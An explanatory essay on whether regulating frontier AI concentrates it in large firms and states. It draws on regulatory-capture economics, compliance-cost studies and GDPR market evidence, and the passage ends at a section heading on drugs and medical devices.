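# Does Regulating Frontier AI Concentrate It in Large Firms and States, and Can Rivals Cooperate Instead?

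## The objection and the terms it uses

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. Researchers and legislators have proposed many rules for it, from requiring developers to publish safety plans to requiring them to hold licences, and the United States has limited China's access to advanced chips. Supporters of such rules want to stop dangerous abilities, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, from spreading unchecked. A long-standing objection is that excluding others gives more power to those still allowed to hold the technology.

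The objection makes two claims. The concentration claim is that restricting frontier AI concentrates it in the large firms and states that are still allowed to have it. Large firms can obtain licences and absorb compliance costs, while states control the chips and decide which models may circulate. The cooperation claim is that the usual remedy, shared international control, is unavailable because rival states have no framework for it. The two claims rest on different evidence, and one can accept either without the other.

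### Why so few can build a frontier model

A frontier model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. A developer trains it by running enormous amounts of text and other data through it and gradually adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. The same model can draft letters, write software and answer questions about chemistry without being programmed for each one, and its developer cannot list in advance everything it will be able to do. The trained weights are stored in a file. The developer can keep the file private and sell access to the model over the internet, or publish it as an open-weight model, which anyone with enough hardware can run and modify.

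Training uses compute, or processing power, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single addition or multiplication. Many proposals use the figure of 10^26 FLOP. A chip that sustained 10^15 operations a second would take 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years, to perform that many. Ten thousand such chips working together would take just under four months.

The cost of developing a frontier model has risen quickly. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that much of the present argument draws on, put it at tens of millions of dollars for the most advanced models of the day, and estimated that a training run of 10^26 FLOP would cost around $100 million or more in compute alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the cost at hundreds of millions or billions,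 and counted only five to ten American firms producing such systems. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions and calls the necessary compute increasingly scarce. Cost therefore excludes many developers before any regulation applies. That weakens the charge that rules cause concentration, though it also means that the firms a licence would favour already exist.

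Running a trained model costs far less than training one, and copying it costs almost nothing. Anderljung and colleagues base much of their argument on this difference in cost, because it means many more people could misuse a dangerous model than could make one.

### The regulatory tools and the proposal of 2023

The white paper, whose 24 contributors included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, set out measures of increasing strictness. Companies could certify themselves. Governments could require disclosure or audits, or empower a supervisory authority to fine offenders and, in the worst cases, bar them from the market. The strictest measure was a licensing regime, which would forbid developing or releasing a model until a public authority had approved the developer or the model. A licence for release would resemble drug approval, while one for development would resemble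 the certificates that American law requires for experimental aircraft. The argument for licensing development was that a model can be stolen before its release.

Public debate often runs these tools together. They differ most in whether a developer has to wait for someone's consent.

| Tool | What it does | Does the developer need prior consent? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Forbids development or release without official approval | Yes | The 2023 proposal |
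| Transparency duty | Obliges developers to publish safety plans or report incidents | No | California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act |
| Third-party audit | Obliges developers to let an outside body check their practices | No, unless the law makes a pass a condition of release | An Illinois law that will require independent auditors |
| Compute threshold | Fixes which models a duty covers | Depends on the duty | 10^26 FLOP in California's SB 1047, a bill vetoed in 2024 |
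| Export control | Restricts supply of goods, software or model access to foreign buyers or users | Often, for the sale | American limits on chips for China |

*Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) is the source for the state laws in the table and also describes an unusual use of export controls. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic, an American developer, suspend access to its newest models on national security grounds. Officials lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. While it lasted, the order had roughly the same effect on a domestic firm as withdrawing a licence would have had, without any licensing statute.

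A compute threshold determines which firms a law's duties apply to, so a badly placed one puts those duties on the wrong firms. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite o1-mini, a small model OpenAI released in September 2024. It could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics, but SB 1047 would almost certainly not have covered it. A fixed threshold also covers more developers each year as compute gets cheaper. Ball and Ramakrishnan would base coverage on the company instead, for example on whether it spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They argue that a high enough cutoff spares small firms and so eases the pressure toward concentration.

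Anderljung and colleagues reserved licences for the riskiest activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate, and did not recommend licensing the models of 2023. They conceded that a licensing regime could centralise power in the licensed companies and that governments could abuse the authority to constrain development. They also conceded that regulators who depend on industry for expertise risk regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. Their remedies included subsidies for smaller developers' compliance costs, a clear exemption below a compute threshold, and powers against abuses of market dominance. A legislature would have to add and maintain these safeguards, because a licensing statute does not automatically include them.

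### From restriction to concentration

Howard's *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) is the fullest reply from the open-source side. (Anderljung and colleagues thank him for feedback on their draft.) He argues that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose tool will never do harm, so a regulator who insists on safe models must keep the public away from the models themselves and allow only a narrow service, such as a chat window. People inside the company can still adapt the full model, study its weights and use it to build the next one, so their lead grows. A licence then requires every entrant to ask permission before matching the state of the art, and Howard thinks the board granting it could become the most powerful group in the world.

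In economics, the licence is a barrier to entry, meaning a cost or prohibition that entrants must overcome and that incumbents, the firms already in the market, either do not face or can bear more easily.

Howard also argues that the controls would fail, because weights are easy to steal and volunteers could pool home computers to train models. He thinks the controls would still concentrate AI, because some people could evade them more easily than others. The rich could train their own models and the unscrupulous could steal them, while ordinary users could only use models through a chat window. He put the cost of training a model at about $100 million, which is within reach of any company in the Fortune Global 2000. If training cost billions, far fewer companies could afford it.

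Tom Wheeler, who chaired the US Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, reached a similar conclusion from experience. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress for an agency to license AI. Wheeler replied in *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (Brookings, 2024) that a licence is first of all an act of exclusion. His commission oversaw more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum, and he wrote that the commercial ones enriched incumbents and created near-monopolies. He noted that the parallel is imperfect because airwaves are scarce, whereas anyone can download an open model. He therefore expected "pirate" AI to evade licensing, much as pirate radio does.

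The argument about state power concerns enforcement. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that a government serious about stopping capabilities from spreading would have to restrict open-weight models and even paid access to capable ones. That, they argue, would require a licensing regime with continuing authority over what companies may release, and each new capability would prompt a further demand. Narayanan says more bluntly in slides for a World Bank conference that many proposed defences against superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, require concentrating both corporate and government power.

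None of this automatically applies to milder tools. A transparency duty excludes no one, and the critics of licensing mostly accept it. Howard would require disclosure from anyone who connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and would regulate high-risk uses. Wheeler wants enforceable standards and a dedicated federal regulator. Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency and auditing among the points on which both sides agree, and they consider chip export controls a modest intervention. Disclosure still requires staff time and legal fees, which weigh more on small firms if the law covers them. Lawyers can address that objection by drafting the law to limit the size and reach of the burden, but they cannot draft around a prohibition in the same way.

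### Who is arguing

The people who make these points want quite different things. Open-source advocates such as Howard and Konwinski want wide access to powerful models, and Konwinski asks for a research commons with frontier-scale compute and public and philanthropic money. Free-market critics distrust any requirement to get permission. In Marginal Revolution's *Jeremy Howard on AI Safety and the Age of Disenlightenment* (2023), one economics blogger recommended Howard's essay for its "basic truths".

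Antimonopoly critics share the fear of a few dominant firms, but they conclude that there should be more regulation. Ramzanali and Lenhart call for a new expert agency to enforce safety testing, competition and data protection together. They argue that rules for a handful of frontier companies don't address the cloud, search and app-store markets that AI depends on. Safety advocates, including many contributors to the 2023 white paper, hold that severe risks can justify restrictions. They treat concentration as a side effect that the restrictions should be designed to limit.

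Governments outside the United States and China also worry that strict rules might drive innovation elsewhere. The legal scholar Simon Chesterman wrote in Just Security in 2023 that most states feared overregulating AI more than underregulating it for this reason, and that smaller jurisdictions have to follow rules that others make.

### Why shared control looks out of reach

Chesterman had himself proposed an international agency for AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects civilian nuclear programmes. The IAEA rests on a bargain in which states share the benefits of nuclear technology in exchange for a promise not to make weapons from it. He then explained why this bargain transfers badly to AI. Nuclear energy involves well-defined processes and particular materials, and nuclear weapons are expensive to build and hard to hide.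 AI is a loosely defined category, and its weaponised forms are likely to be inexpensive and easy to hide. International organisations also make little room for private companies, which hold most of the technology. *The AI Power Paradox*, an essay on AI and sovereignty, concludes that technology companies must therefore be included. Chesterman also noted that diplomats negotiated the IAEA while the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were still being felt, whereas AI has produced nothing comparable.

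Geopolitical tension makes all this harder. A state that distrusts its rival will want verification, a way for parties to an agreement to check that the others are keeping it. It will also fear breakout, a secret or sudden advance by a party that leaves the agreement to gain a lead.

### The dilemma, and where it could fail

Together, the claims imply that a government has only two options, both bad. It can regulate alone, which either entrenches a few holders of frontier AI at home or lets a rival abroad take the lead, or it can wait for common rules that nobody can agree on.

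A country that regulates alone may entrench its leading firms and lose ground to rival states, but the two harms do not always occur together. A rule that mainly shuts out newcomers puts little burden on the leading firms, so it does little to help a rival. A rule that slows the leading firms gives up some of the country's lead but does less to entrench them. Critics who say one law does both harms therefore need a further argument. Howard offers one possibility, that a market without new entrants innovates less, so protected firms eventually fall behind. Whether that happens fast enough to matter between rival states is an empirical question.

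The concentration claim fails if the rule excludes nobody who would otherwise have competed, or if the exclusion has other causes. Konwinski blames the incentives of a few organisations, and Howard describes companies using their models to build better models and gathering more and more data from their users, all without help from a regulator. The relevant comparison is therefore between concentration with and without the rule. Those the rule excludes may also obtain the capability anyway. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the frontier and publicly available models at a few months at most. If they are right, a licence gives only a short head start, unless the government also restricts open-weight models, which would make the claim strong again.

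The cooperation claim depends on whether states would gain by cheating and whether others would catch them. Even sceptics of international control describe the facts differently. Kapoor and Narayanan see no physical bottleneck in AI like the enriched uranium that made nuclear rules partly enforceable. Chesterman notes that chips are physical objects, which inspectors can examine. Both can be right, because techniques spread freely but the largest training runs still need many chips.

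The claims also don't always follow from one another. National rules give a rival the lead only if the rival stays unregulated or the cost of compliance is large, and Chesterman lists both China and the European Union among the powers able to impose tough controls. Anderljung and colleagues would apply rules to the models that people in a jurisdiction use, wherever the developer is based. This would weaken a company's threat to move abroad, but it wouldn't constrain a state that builds models for its own purposes. Even a successful agreement among rivals might leave frontier AI with the few states that already have the chips.

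## How safety rules can shut out competitors in theory

Much of the support for the concentration claim comes from economic theories older than AI. These theories explain why established firms might ask for rules, or profit from rules that others asked for, and each has observable consequences.

### Why an industry might ask to be regulated

The Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it to benefit themselves rather than to protect the public. American oil refiners, for example, had obtained quotas on imported petroleum, which by his figures cost the country at least $5 billion a year in higher prices. Stigler argued that this powerful industry sought quotas instead of cash because refiners would have had to share a subsidy with every newcomer it attracted, whereas a limit on entry keeps the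 gains with existing firms.

From this, Stigler hypothesized that any industry with enough political power to use the state will try to control entry. Industries also seek subsidies, official price-fixing, and measures against substitute products, such as those butter producers sought against margarine. Voters rarely stop them, because each voter loses too little to study the question, while each firm gains enough to pay for a campaign. He also conjectured that a more concentrated industry can put more resources into such a campaign, which would fit frontier AI, since it has only a handful of developers.

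Some of his evidence was striking. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not admitted a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let trucks carry 14,000 pounds if they served one railway station, but only 7,000 if they served two or more and so competed with the railway. His statistical tests were weaker. He tested whether larger and more urban occupations had obtained licensing laws earlier, but in 11 occupations fewer than half of his estimates were statistically significant, and he called the results "not robust".

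If Stigler was right, leading AI developers should prefer permits to subsidies that anyone could claim, and few newcomers should appear once a permit board exists. Determined opposition to permits from those developers would count against his theory. A 2021 retrospective in ProMarket, the online magazine of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, argues that industries have opposed new regulation too often for the theory to explain how regulation begins, but that it is more useful for explaining what happens afterwards. Another ProMarket essay says his most famous line, that industries acquire regulation "as a rule", is overstated. *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, by Carrigan and Coglianese, points out that Stigler did not use the phrase "regulatory capture" in his article.

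Stigler's theory supports the claim that regulation protects existing firms from newcomers more clearly than the claim that it favors the largest firms. He thought that small firms already in an industry gain influence when politics replaces the market, because legislators count them as constituents. For example, the smallest oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input, while the largest received only 3.8%.

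A rule can also exclude firms without anyone intending it. The economist Sam Peltzman makes this point in a milder restatement of Stigler, which Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises. American law requires proof that new drugs are safe and effective, which may benefit patients on balance, but large established companies can handle the expense far better than small innovators.

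### How a firm can profit from a rule that costs it money

Salop and Scheffman (1983), in *Raising Rivals' Costs*, showed when a company can profit by supporting a rule it will have to pay for. They compared this strategy with predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss until a competitor gives up, in return for an uncertain reward later. Raising a rival's costs can be profitable immediately, because the rival cuts its output and the price rises. One of their examples is a mandatory product standard that excludes rivals and costs the dominant firm almost nothing.

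Their model has one dominant firm and a fringe of small competitors. The dominant firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. With demand otherwise unchanged, that requires

m / a > 1 + e / (s × (1 − k))

where m is the increase in the small firms' marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit), a is the increase in the dominant firm's average cost, and k is the dominant firm's market share. The other two terms measure responses to price: e is how readily customers stop buying when it rises, and s is how readily the small firms expand. Suppose the dominant firm has 60% of the market, e is 1 and s is 2. The right-hand side is then 2.25, so a rule that adds $1 to the dominant firm's average cost pays off only if it adds more than $2.25 to the small firms' marginal cost. At a market share of 90% the figure rises to $6, because holding back a tiny fringe barely moves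 the price.

If this mechanism is at work, small firms should produce less or close after the rule takes effect, prices should rise, and the dominant firm's profits should grow, whatever anyone's motives. Salop and Scheffman treated a strategy as exclusionary if it was profitable for the dominant firm, injured competitors and left consumers worse off. A safety rule could fail to meet the last condition, because consumers may gain even at a higher price if the rule makes a product trustworthy enough that people want more of it. Their definition also considers only buyers and sellers, so it leaves out the bystanders whom a rule against AI-assisted attacks would protect.

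### Sincere allies and uniform rules

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined a federal council to review proposed regulations, and he was surprised that industry representatives did not always oppose the expensive ones. Some feared he would succeed in getting rid of those regulations. Yandle explained this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) using the example of laws that close American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for such laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sell liquor illegally, support them because they shut legal competitors for the day.

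Yandle also argued that regulators tend to prefer simple rules that apply to everyone, because they are blamed for mistakes, have to enforce the rules and face angry legislators. For instance, regulators required petrochemical plants to cut emissions by the same percentage at every chimney, although a target for the whole plant would have cut emissions as much for less money. Uniform rules can affect competition because a duty that one firm meets easily can ruin another.

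In AI policy, the Baptists would be people who fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers would be developers hoping that a licence will keep out rivals. In theory, both groups would back the same bill, and the companies would defend it against repeal. Their alliance is not evidence of whether the Baptists are right about the danger. It also doesn't show which kind of supporter a given company is, since a sincere developer would back the bill too. A company's response to amendments is a better test. For example, a company seeking protection from competition has a reason to oppose public money for small competitors' audits, while a company that cares only about safety does not.

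The alliances can also break up. Yandle noted that new technology can leave firms hampered by the rules that once protected them, and he thought this had happened to the American telephone monopoly. In a later article, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, he called his theory "perhaps novel but crude".

### When the industry knows more than its regulator

Companies can capture a regulator that has to learn from them, even without a public campaign. In *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, Laffont and Tirole (1991) analysed a legislature that relies on an agency to oversee a firm. The firm knows its own costs, but the legislature does not. If the agency finds out that the costs are low and reports this, the legislature will set tougher terms, so the firm has a reason to reward the agency for staying silent, perhaps with jobs or political support. Laffont and Tirole found that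 an interest group has more power when it benefits from inefficient regulation. They measured inefficiency by how much more the industry knows than the legislature.

Their remedy is to reduce what the firm can gain from concealment. A legislature worried about capture will choose payment schemes that let the firm keep less of any saving it makes, even though this weakens its incentive to be efficient.

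The theory concerns costs, but safety poses a similar problem because a developer knows more about its model's dangerous abilities than an official who reads its report. If the theory carries over, an agency with its own testers should reach tougher conclusions than one that depends on company data. An agency without testers might also write standards around the methods that leading developers already use, which newcomers would then have to copy. This can happen without corruption. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, observes that capture often grows out of ordinary contact between officials and companies, especially in technical fields where officials find it hard not to defer to the companies.

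### What a $10 million audit does to firms of different sizes

Suppose a law requires every AI developer to run an audit programme that costs $10 million a year, whatever the developer's size. Some actual AI laws, however, contain exemptions based on revenue.

| Developer's annual revenue | Audit as a share of revenue | Share if the law exempts firms below $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 50% | 0% |
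| $600 million | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| $10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Without the exemption, the smallest firm's burden relative to revenue is 500 times the largest firm's. The exemption reduces the smallest firm's cost to zero, but a firm with $600 million in revenue still bears nearly 17 times the largest firm's relative burden. The exemption also discourages growth near the threshold. A firm that grows from $499 million to $501 million gains $2 million in revenue and a $10 million bill, so it may prefer to stay below the threshold for a while. Duties that increase gradually would make this jump in cost smaller. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) proposes a similar approach, borrowed from banking rules, in which requirements rise with a developer's capabilities and reach, and small and open-source projects are spared the heaviest compliance work.

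An audit of this kind is a fixed cost, so it does not grow with each extra customer. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals fixed costs* that earlier theory mostly dealt with costs that do. A fixed cost gives a firm that stays in business no direct reason to produce less. It reduces competition mainly by causing firms to close or never start, which is also harder to observe because there is no record of companies that were never founded.

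Whether the audit keeps anyone out depends on what else an entrant must pay. If competing at the frontier takes a $1 billion training run, a $10 million audit in the first year adds 1%. An entrant that cannot raise the billion stays out even without the audit, and one that can will probably find another $10 million, so capital is the binding barrier, meaning the one whose removal would let the entrant in. For a start-up that adapts an open-weight model for $2 million, the audit would cost five times as much as development, so compliance would be the binding barrier. Revenue can also understate what a developer can afford, since one with $20 million in sales and $2 billion from investors can easily pay for the audit.

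A licence can cost much more than the paperwork. If approval takes six months and investors expect 10% a year, a finished $1 billion model costs its owner about $50 million in financing while it waits. An incumbent with other models on sale can withstand that delay more easily than an entrant with none. If the authority refuses the licence, more capital won't help. An audit duty is likely to keep entrants out only if it covers developers working far below the frontier, rather than just firms that already spend billions.

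### Whether restriction disarms the public

Howard's objection extends beyond market shares to what he calls "Dislightenment", a reversal of the Enlightenment, when Western societies began to share education, the vote and powerful tools instead of reserving them for an elite. He thinks strict rules on development would be unnecessary if AI stalls at moderate abilities, and that people could live with the some regulatory capture the rules might bring. But he argues that the same rules would do far more damage if AI becomes the most powerful technology in history. Those with full access would extend their lead, and ambitious people would work their way into the companies and government offices that controlled it.

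Restricting powerful models to a few companies would also deprive everyone else of a means of defence. Howard thinks most people would use the models to create and protect, so he considers it safest to let many specialists in computer security and biological weapons study them and prepare for attacks. He compares this with open-source software, whose users can inspect and repair the code. He argues that a handful of closed companies would be a single point of failure, and cites a warning by Kapoor and Narayanan that reliance on a few models may worsen security risks. He also wants governments to strengthen vulnerable infrastructure, using AI to help find the weak points.

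One objection is that wide release also helps attackers. Ball points out that anyone holding a model's weights can remove its safeguards, often with very little compute, and that developers often cannot monitor how people use their open-weight models. Even if most people mean well, as Howard believes, one person is enough to carry out some attacks.

Much depends on how quickly defenders can act on what they learn. When a model finds a flaw in a program, the program's maintainers can send users a repair over the internet. Defending against biological threats takes longer. Howard's own example is a benchtop DNA printer that turns out to be able to make a dangerous pathogen. Attackers could act before every such machine was secured, and Howard admits that securing them all would be a big job, though a smaller and less invasive one than restricting the world's computers.

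More powerful AI makes a monopoly on access more dangerous, but it also increases the harm that one attacker with an open model could do, so Howard's two futures do not settle the argument in favour of openness. In 2025 Ball judged that the benefits of open models at the frontier probably outweighed the added risk, but that this could change with later systems. Delayed release is one possible compromise. Ball describes the frontier as a preview of abilities that many more people will soon have, and defenders could use the delay to prepare. But somebody would have to decide which researchers, companies and governments received access first, and Howard's concern about concentrated power would apply to that choice.

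### Markets that concentrate without regulation

In all of these arguments, regulation is what might create a small group of powerful firms. The law review article *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* starts from the observation that this group already exists. It divides the industry into chip, cloud computing, model and application layers. When it was written, Nvidia had between 80 and 95% of the market for the graphics chips used in AI, a single Dutch company made the machines needed to produce the smallest chips, and three firms dominated cloud computing. Applications looked competitive, but they depended on the layers below.

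On this view, leaving the market alone preserves the oligopoly. Antitrust lawsuits come after the damage and can take years, so the article favours rules that apply in advance. A government could require cloud companies to serve rival model developers on equal terms, require systems to be interoperable, or forbid a firm from owning businesses at several layers of the AI supply chain. It could also offer public computing facilities. Open-weight models are only a partial remedy, because their developers still need chips and cloud services from the same few suppliers, which can favour their own products.

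This is a reply to anyone who compares a licensing regime with an imaginary open market. A licence could still reduce competition, because even a market with few firms can lose its last potential entrants. The effect depends on the type of rule, since a licence constrains newcomers while an equal-access duty constrains the incumbent.

Stigler's work raises a harder objection to the article's remedies, many of which come from the law of networks, platforms and utilities. Several of his examples of blocked entry, including airlines and trucking, come from industries regulated in that tradition. The article also proposes regulating rates, and Stigler lists official price-setting among the favours that industries seek. A regulator created to open the AI market would therefore need protection from the firms already in it. The antimonopoly case for acting early is that those firms will be even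 better placed to resist later.

### Competing regulators

Ball proposes that several competing private bodies regulate frontier AI. He doubts that a single public agency could keep up with the technology, and he expects many groups besides AI companies to try to influence such an agency. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies might want rules that make AI less useful as a substitute for their services, for instance by requiring a licensed professional to review its output. Stigler describes railways seeking similar limits on competition from trucks.

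Under Ball's plan, a government commission would license private organisations to set safety standards. Developers could choose to join one, which would audit them every year. In return, certified developers would be protected from tort lawsuits (civil claims for injury or loss) over harm caused by customers who misused their models, unless the developers had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Competition among the organisations should hold down costs and encourage better methods, and some could specialise in start-ups or open-weight models. Ball took much of this from a 2023 paper on "regulatory markets" by the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic.

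Developers might choose the most lenient private body. To discourage this, Ball would let the commission revoke a body's licence after a serious failure, and every developer it had certified would then lose legal protection. Careful developers would therefore have a reason to avoid a lax body that also certified careless ones. Ball calls this a blunt instrument, and a commission might hesitate to use it if one body had certified most of the leading developers, because they would all be exposed to lawsuits at once.

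Private regulators can be captured too, and Ball accepts that keeping them independent would be a key challenge. Much of their expertise would have to come from frontier AI companies, and some staff might still have a financial interest in those companies. Ball suggests making staff sell such holdings, keeping recent industry employees off the boards and capping the share of staff with an industry background. These measures address personal conflicts of interest but not the commercial conflict that arises because a private regulator needs developers to choose it.

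Competition between regulators would not guarantee competition between developers either. Joining is voluntary, but if certification were expensive, large firms could buy legal protection that small ones could not afford. The small firms' relative costs would then rise, as Salop and Scheffman described. The government would also control entry into the regulators' own industry, and by Stigler's reasoning, the licensed regulators would soon want the commission to stop licensing new ones.

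## What statistical studies of other industries found

Economists have tested whether costly rules reduce the number of competitors in industries from mobile apps to medical devices. Most of these studies lack an unaffected market for comparison because a law usually applies to a whole market at once.

### Europe's privacy law and the suppliers of websites

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect on 25 May 2018. It limits what firms may do with personal data, covers foreign firms that target EU residents, and allows fines of up to 4% of a company's global revenue. It doesn't require firms to get permission to operate, so it is closer to a broad compliance duty than to a licence.

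In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied the vendors that supply websites with advertising, visitor statistics, video and similar services. A visitor's browser contacts these vendors directly, so outsiders can see which ones a site uses. The economists scanned more than 27,000 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, using a connection that appeared to come from France.

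One week after the deadline, the average site used 12.4 vendors, down from 14.5. Concentration in the vendor market as a whole rose by 17%, from 146 to 171 on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which adds up the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000, so 171 is still very low, partly because sites use many vendors at once.

| Type of vendor | Change in concentration after 1 week | Change after 27 weeks |
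|---|---|---|
| All vendors | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Audience measurement | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | +3.8% | −3.6% |
| Hosting | +2.3% | −1.5% |

Google and Facebook accounted for the early increase in concentration. Without them, concentration would have fallen slightly. When a site had used both Google's advertising platform and a rival's, and then dropped one, it kept Google's 98.9% of the time.

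The vendors' own compliance costs may explain little of this change. A website that wants to share data with fewer companies can keep the vendor with the best product or the safest legal position. Visitors' consent decisions don't seem to explain the change either, since concentration rose by almost the same number of points on sites with and without a tool for cookie notices or consent. Customers can therefore concentrate a market by responding cautiously to a rule, even if small suppliers could afford to comply with it.

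The overall effect had disappeared by the end of 2018. Of the four largest categories, only advertising was still more concentrated than before the deadline, although several smaller ones, such as security, were too. Weak enforcement may be one reason, since European regulators fined no one in this industry until the end of 2020. Websites' use of vendors was also already growing, by about 6% in the year before the deadline, which could have hidden a lasting effect. Johnson and colleagues had only one scan from before the deadline and no valid control group, since websites outside Europe also changed how they treated European visitors. They consider their estimates for the first week the most credible. Their data showed which vendors sites used, but not prices or revenue, so they could not tell whether the larger vendors used their position to charge more.

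### The missing apps

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found a much larger and longer-lasting effect. The study followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. At the end of 2017, 2.8 million apps were available. By the end of 2018, that number had fallen by almost a million, or about 32%. The rate at which new apps appeared fell by 47.2% after GDPR took effect.

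The apps that left made up a third of the store, but they had few users, and their combined market share averaged only 3.3%. The decline in new apps probably mattered more, because developers cannot easily predict which apps will succeed. The number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations fell by 43.7%, and the number that reached 100,000 fell by 40%. The economists used a model of how users choose between apps to estimate that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they got from the app market. This estimate excludes any benefit of better privacy that users don't appreciate.

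Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) argued that Google, rather than the GDPR, had caused most of the disappearances. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to meet newer technical standards, and it was also getting better at detecting copies and other poor-quality apps. Google's store lost 116,654 apps in one day, more than a month before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed outdated apps, and the total number in its store did not collapse in a similar way.

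Janßen and colleagues do have some evidence that the law caused the exits. Apps that asked for permission to access sensitive data, such as a user's location or contacts, were about twice as likely to leave within a quarter as apps that did not. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch one. But Google's clean-up of intrusive apps could also explain the difference in exits.

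In the year after the law took effect, 42.1% of apps from EU developers disappeared, compared with 37.7% to 50% in six countries outside the EU. Because the rates were similar, the comparison doesn't show whether the law affected developers everywhere or something else removed the apps.

The estimate for new apps is more convincing than the one for exits. New apps fell by about half on Apple's store as well, which a clean-up of Google's store cannot explain. The decline also lasted. Google's store gained roughly 200,000 apps a quarter before the law but only about 60,000 a quarter in 2020. Some other change in the app business could have affected both stores, so the GDPR may not account for the whole decline.

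### Compliance costs weigh most on medium-sized firms

Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, measured what compliance cost firms of different sizes across the American economy, which neither GDPR study did. They rated 19,636 work tasks by how closely each was related to regulation, then combined the ratings with government data on the jobs and wages at about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014. From this they calculated the share of each firm's wage bill that went on compliance.

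The average share was 1.34% on the economists' narrowest definition and 3.33% on their broadest, which included tax work. The share rose with firm size up to about 500 employees, then fell. Medium-sized firms spent a share about 47% higher than the smallest firms and 18% higher than the largest. The pattern held when they compared firms in the same industry and state, and when they followed the same firm as its size changed. It was weaker in manufacturing and utilities.

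They attribute the rise to rules that exempt small firms and the fall to economies of scale, since a large company can assign specialists to compliance. They found no evidence that uneven enforcement played a sizeable role. The smallest firms therefore have some protection, but a firm that outgrows its exemptions pays proportionally more than the largest firms do.

Trebbi and colleagues measured compliance costs at existing firms and did not measure competition. They left out spending on outside lawyers and accountants, and did not separately measure the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system. A new firm pays that set-up cost before it has any sales, so the figures may understate the barrier to entry. Wages are also an awkward measure for an AI developer that spends heavily on computing, because its compliance staff could take up a large share of a small payroll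 and still cost little compared with a training run.

### Why firms stop just below a threshold

Exempting small firms from rules can also discourage them from growing, an effect that is unusually visible in France. A French firm with 50 or more employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, report detailed information on its staff to the labour ministry, and meet several other duties. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, examined data on all French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found that many more had 49 employees than 50. The United States, which did not have these rules, had no similar drop at 50 employees.

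A firm gains little by hiring its 50th employee, but doing so makes it subject to costs that depend on its whole workforce. In the economists' model, a firm prefers to stay at 49 employees if

α f(49) − 49w > α f(n) − τwn − F

where α is the manager's ability, f(n) is the output that n employees produce for a manager of standard ability, and w is the wage. The rule multiplies the cost of every employee by τ and may add a fixed cost F. On the right-hand side, n is the best size for the firm if it decides to cross the threshold.

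Suppose that output grows with the square root of the workforce, the rule adds 2.3% to the cost of each employee, F is zero and wages don't change. A firm that would otherwise have employed 50 to 67 people would then stop at 49. A firm suited to 68 people would cross the threshold but hire only about 65, and larger firms would also shrink by about 4%. Only mid-sized firms would therefore cluster below the threshold, because a firm suited to 500 employees would give up too much by stopping at 49.

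Garicano and colleagues estimated the extra labour cost at 2.3%. They calculated that the rules reduced French welfare by the equivalent of 3.4% of GDP, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Workers lost the most, and large firms also lost. Small firms gained because weaker demand for labour lowered wages and the new duties did not apply to them. In their model, more small firms also open.

This is evidence against the claim that regulation favours large companies in general. A rule with an exemption can shift activity towards small firms, though partly by keeping productive ones from growing. The clustering is plain in the data, but the welfare figures depend on the model. The economists compared the actual distribution of firm sizes with the smooth one they would expect without the rule, not with data from a France that had never adopted it. The benefit to small firms also came through lower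 wages, which AI regulation would be unlikely to cause if a few developers compete worldwide for the same researchers.

### Drugs and medical devices

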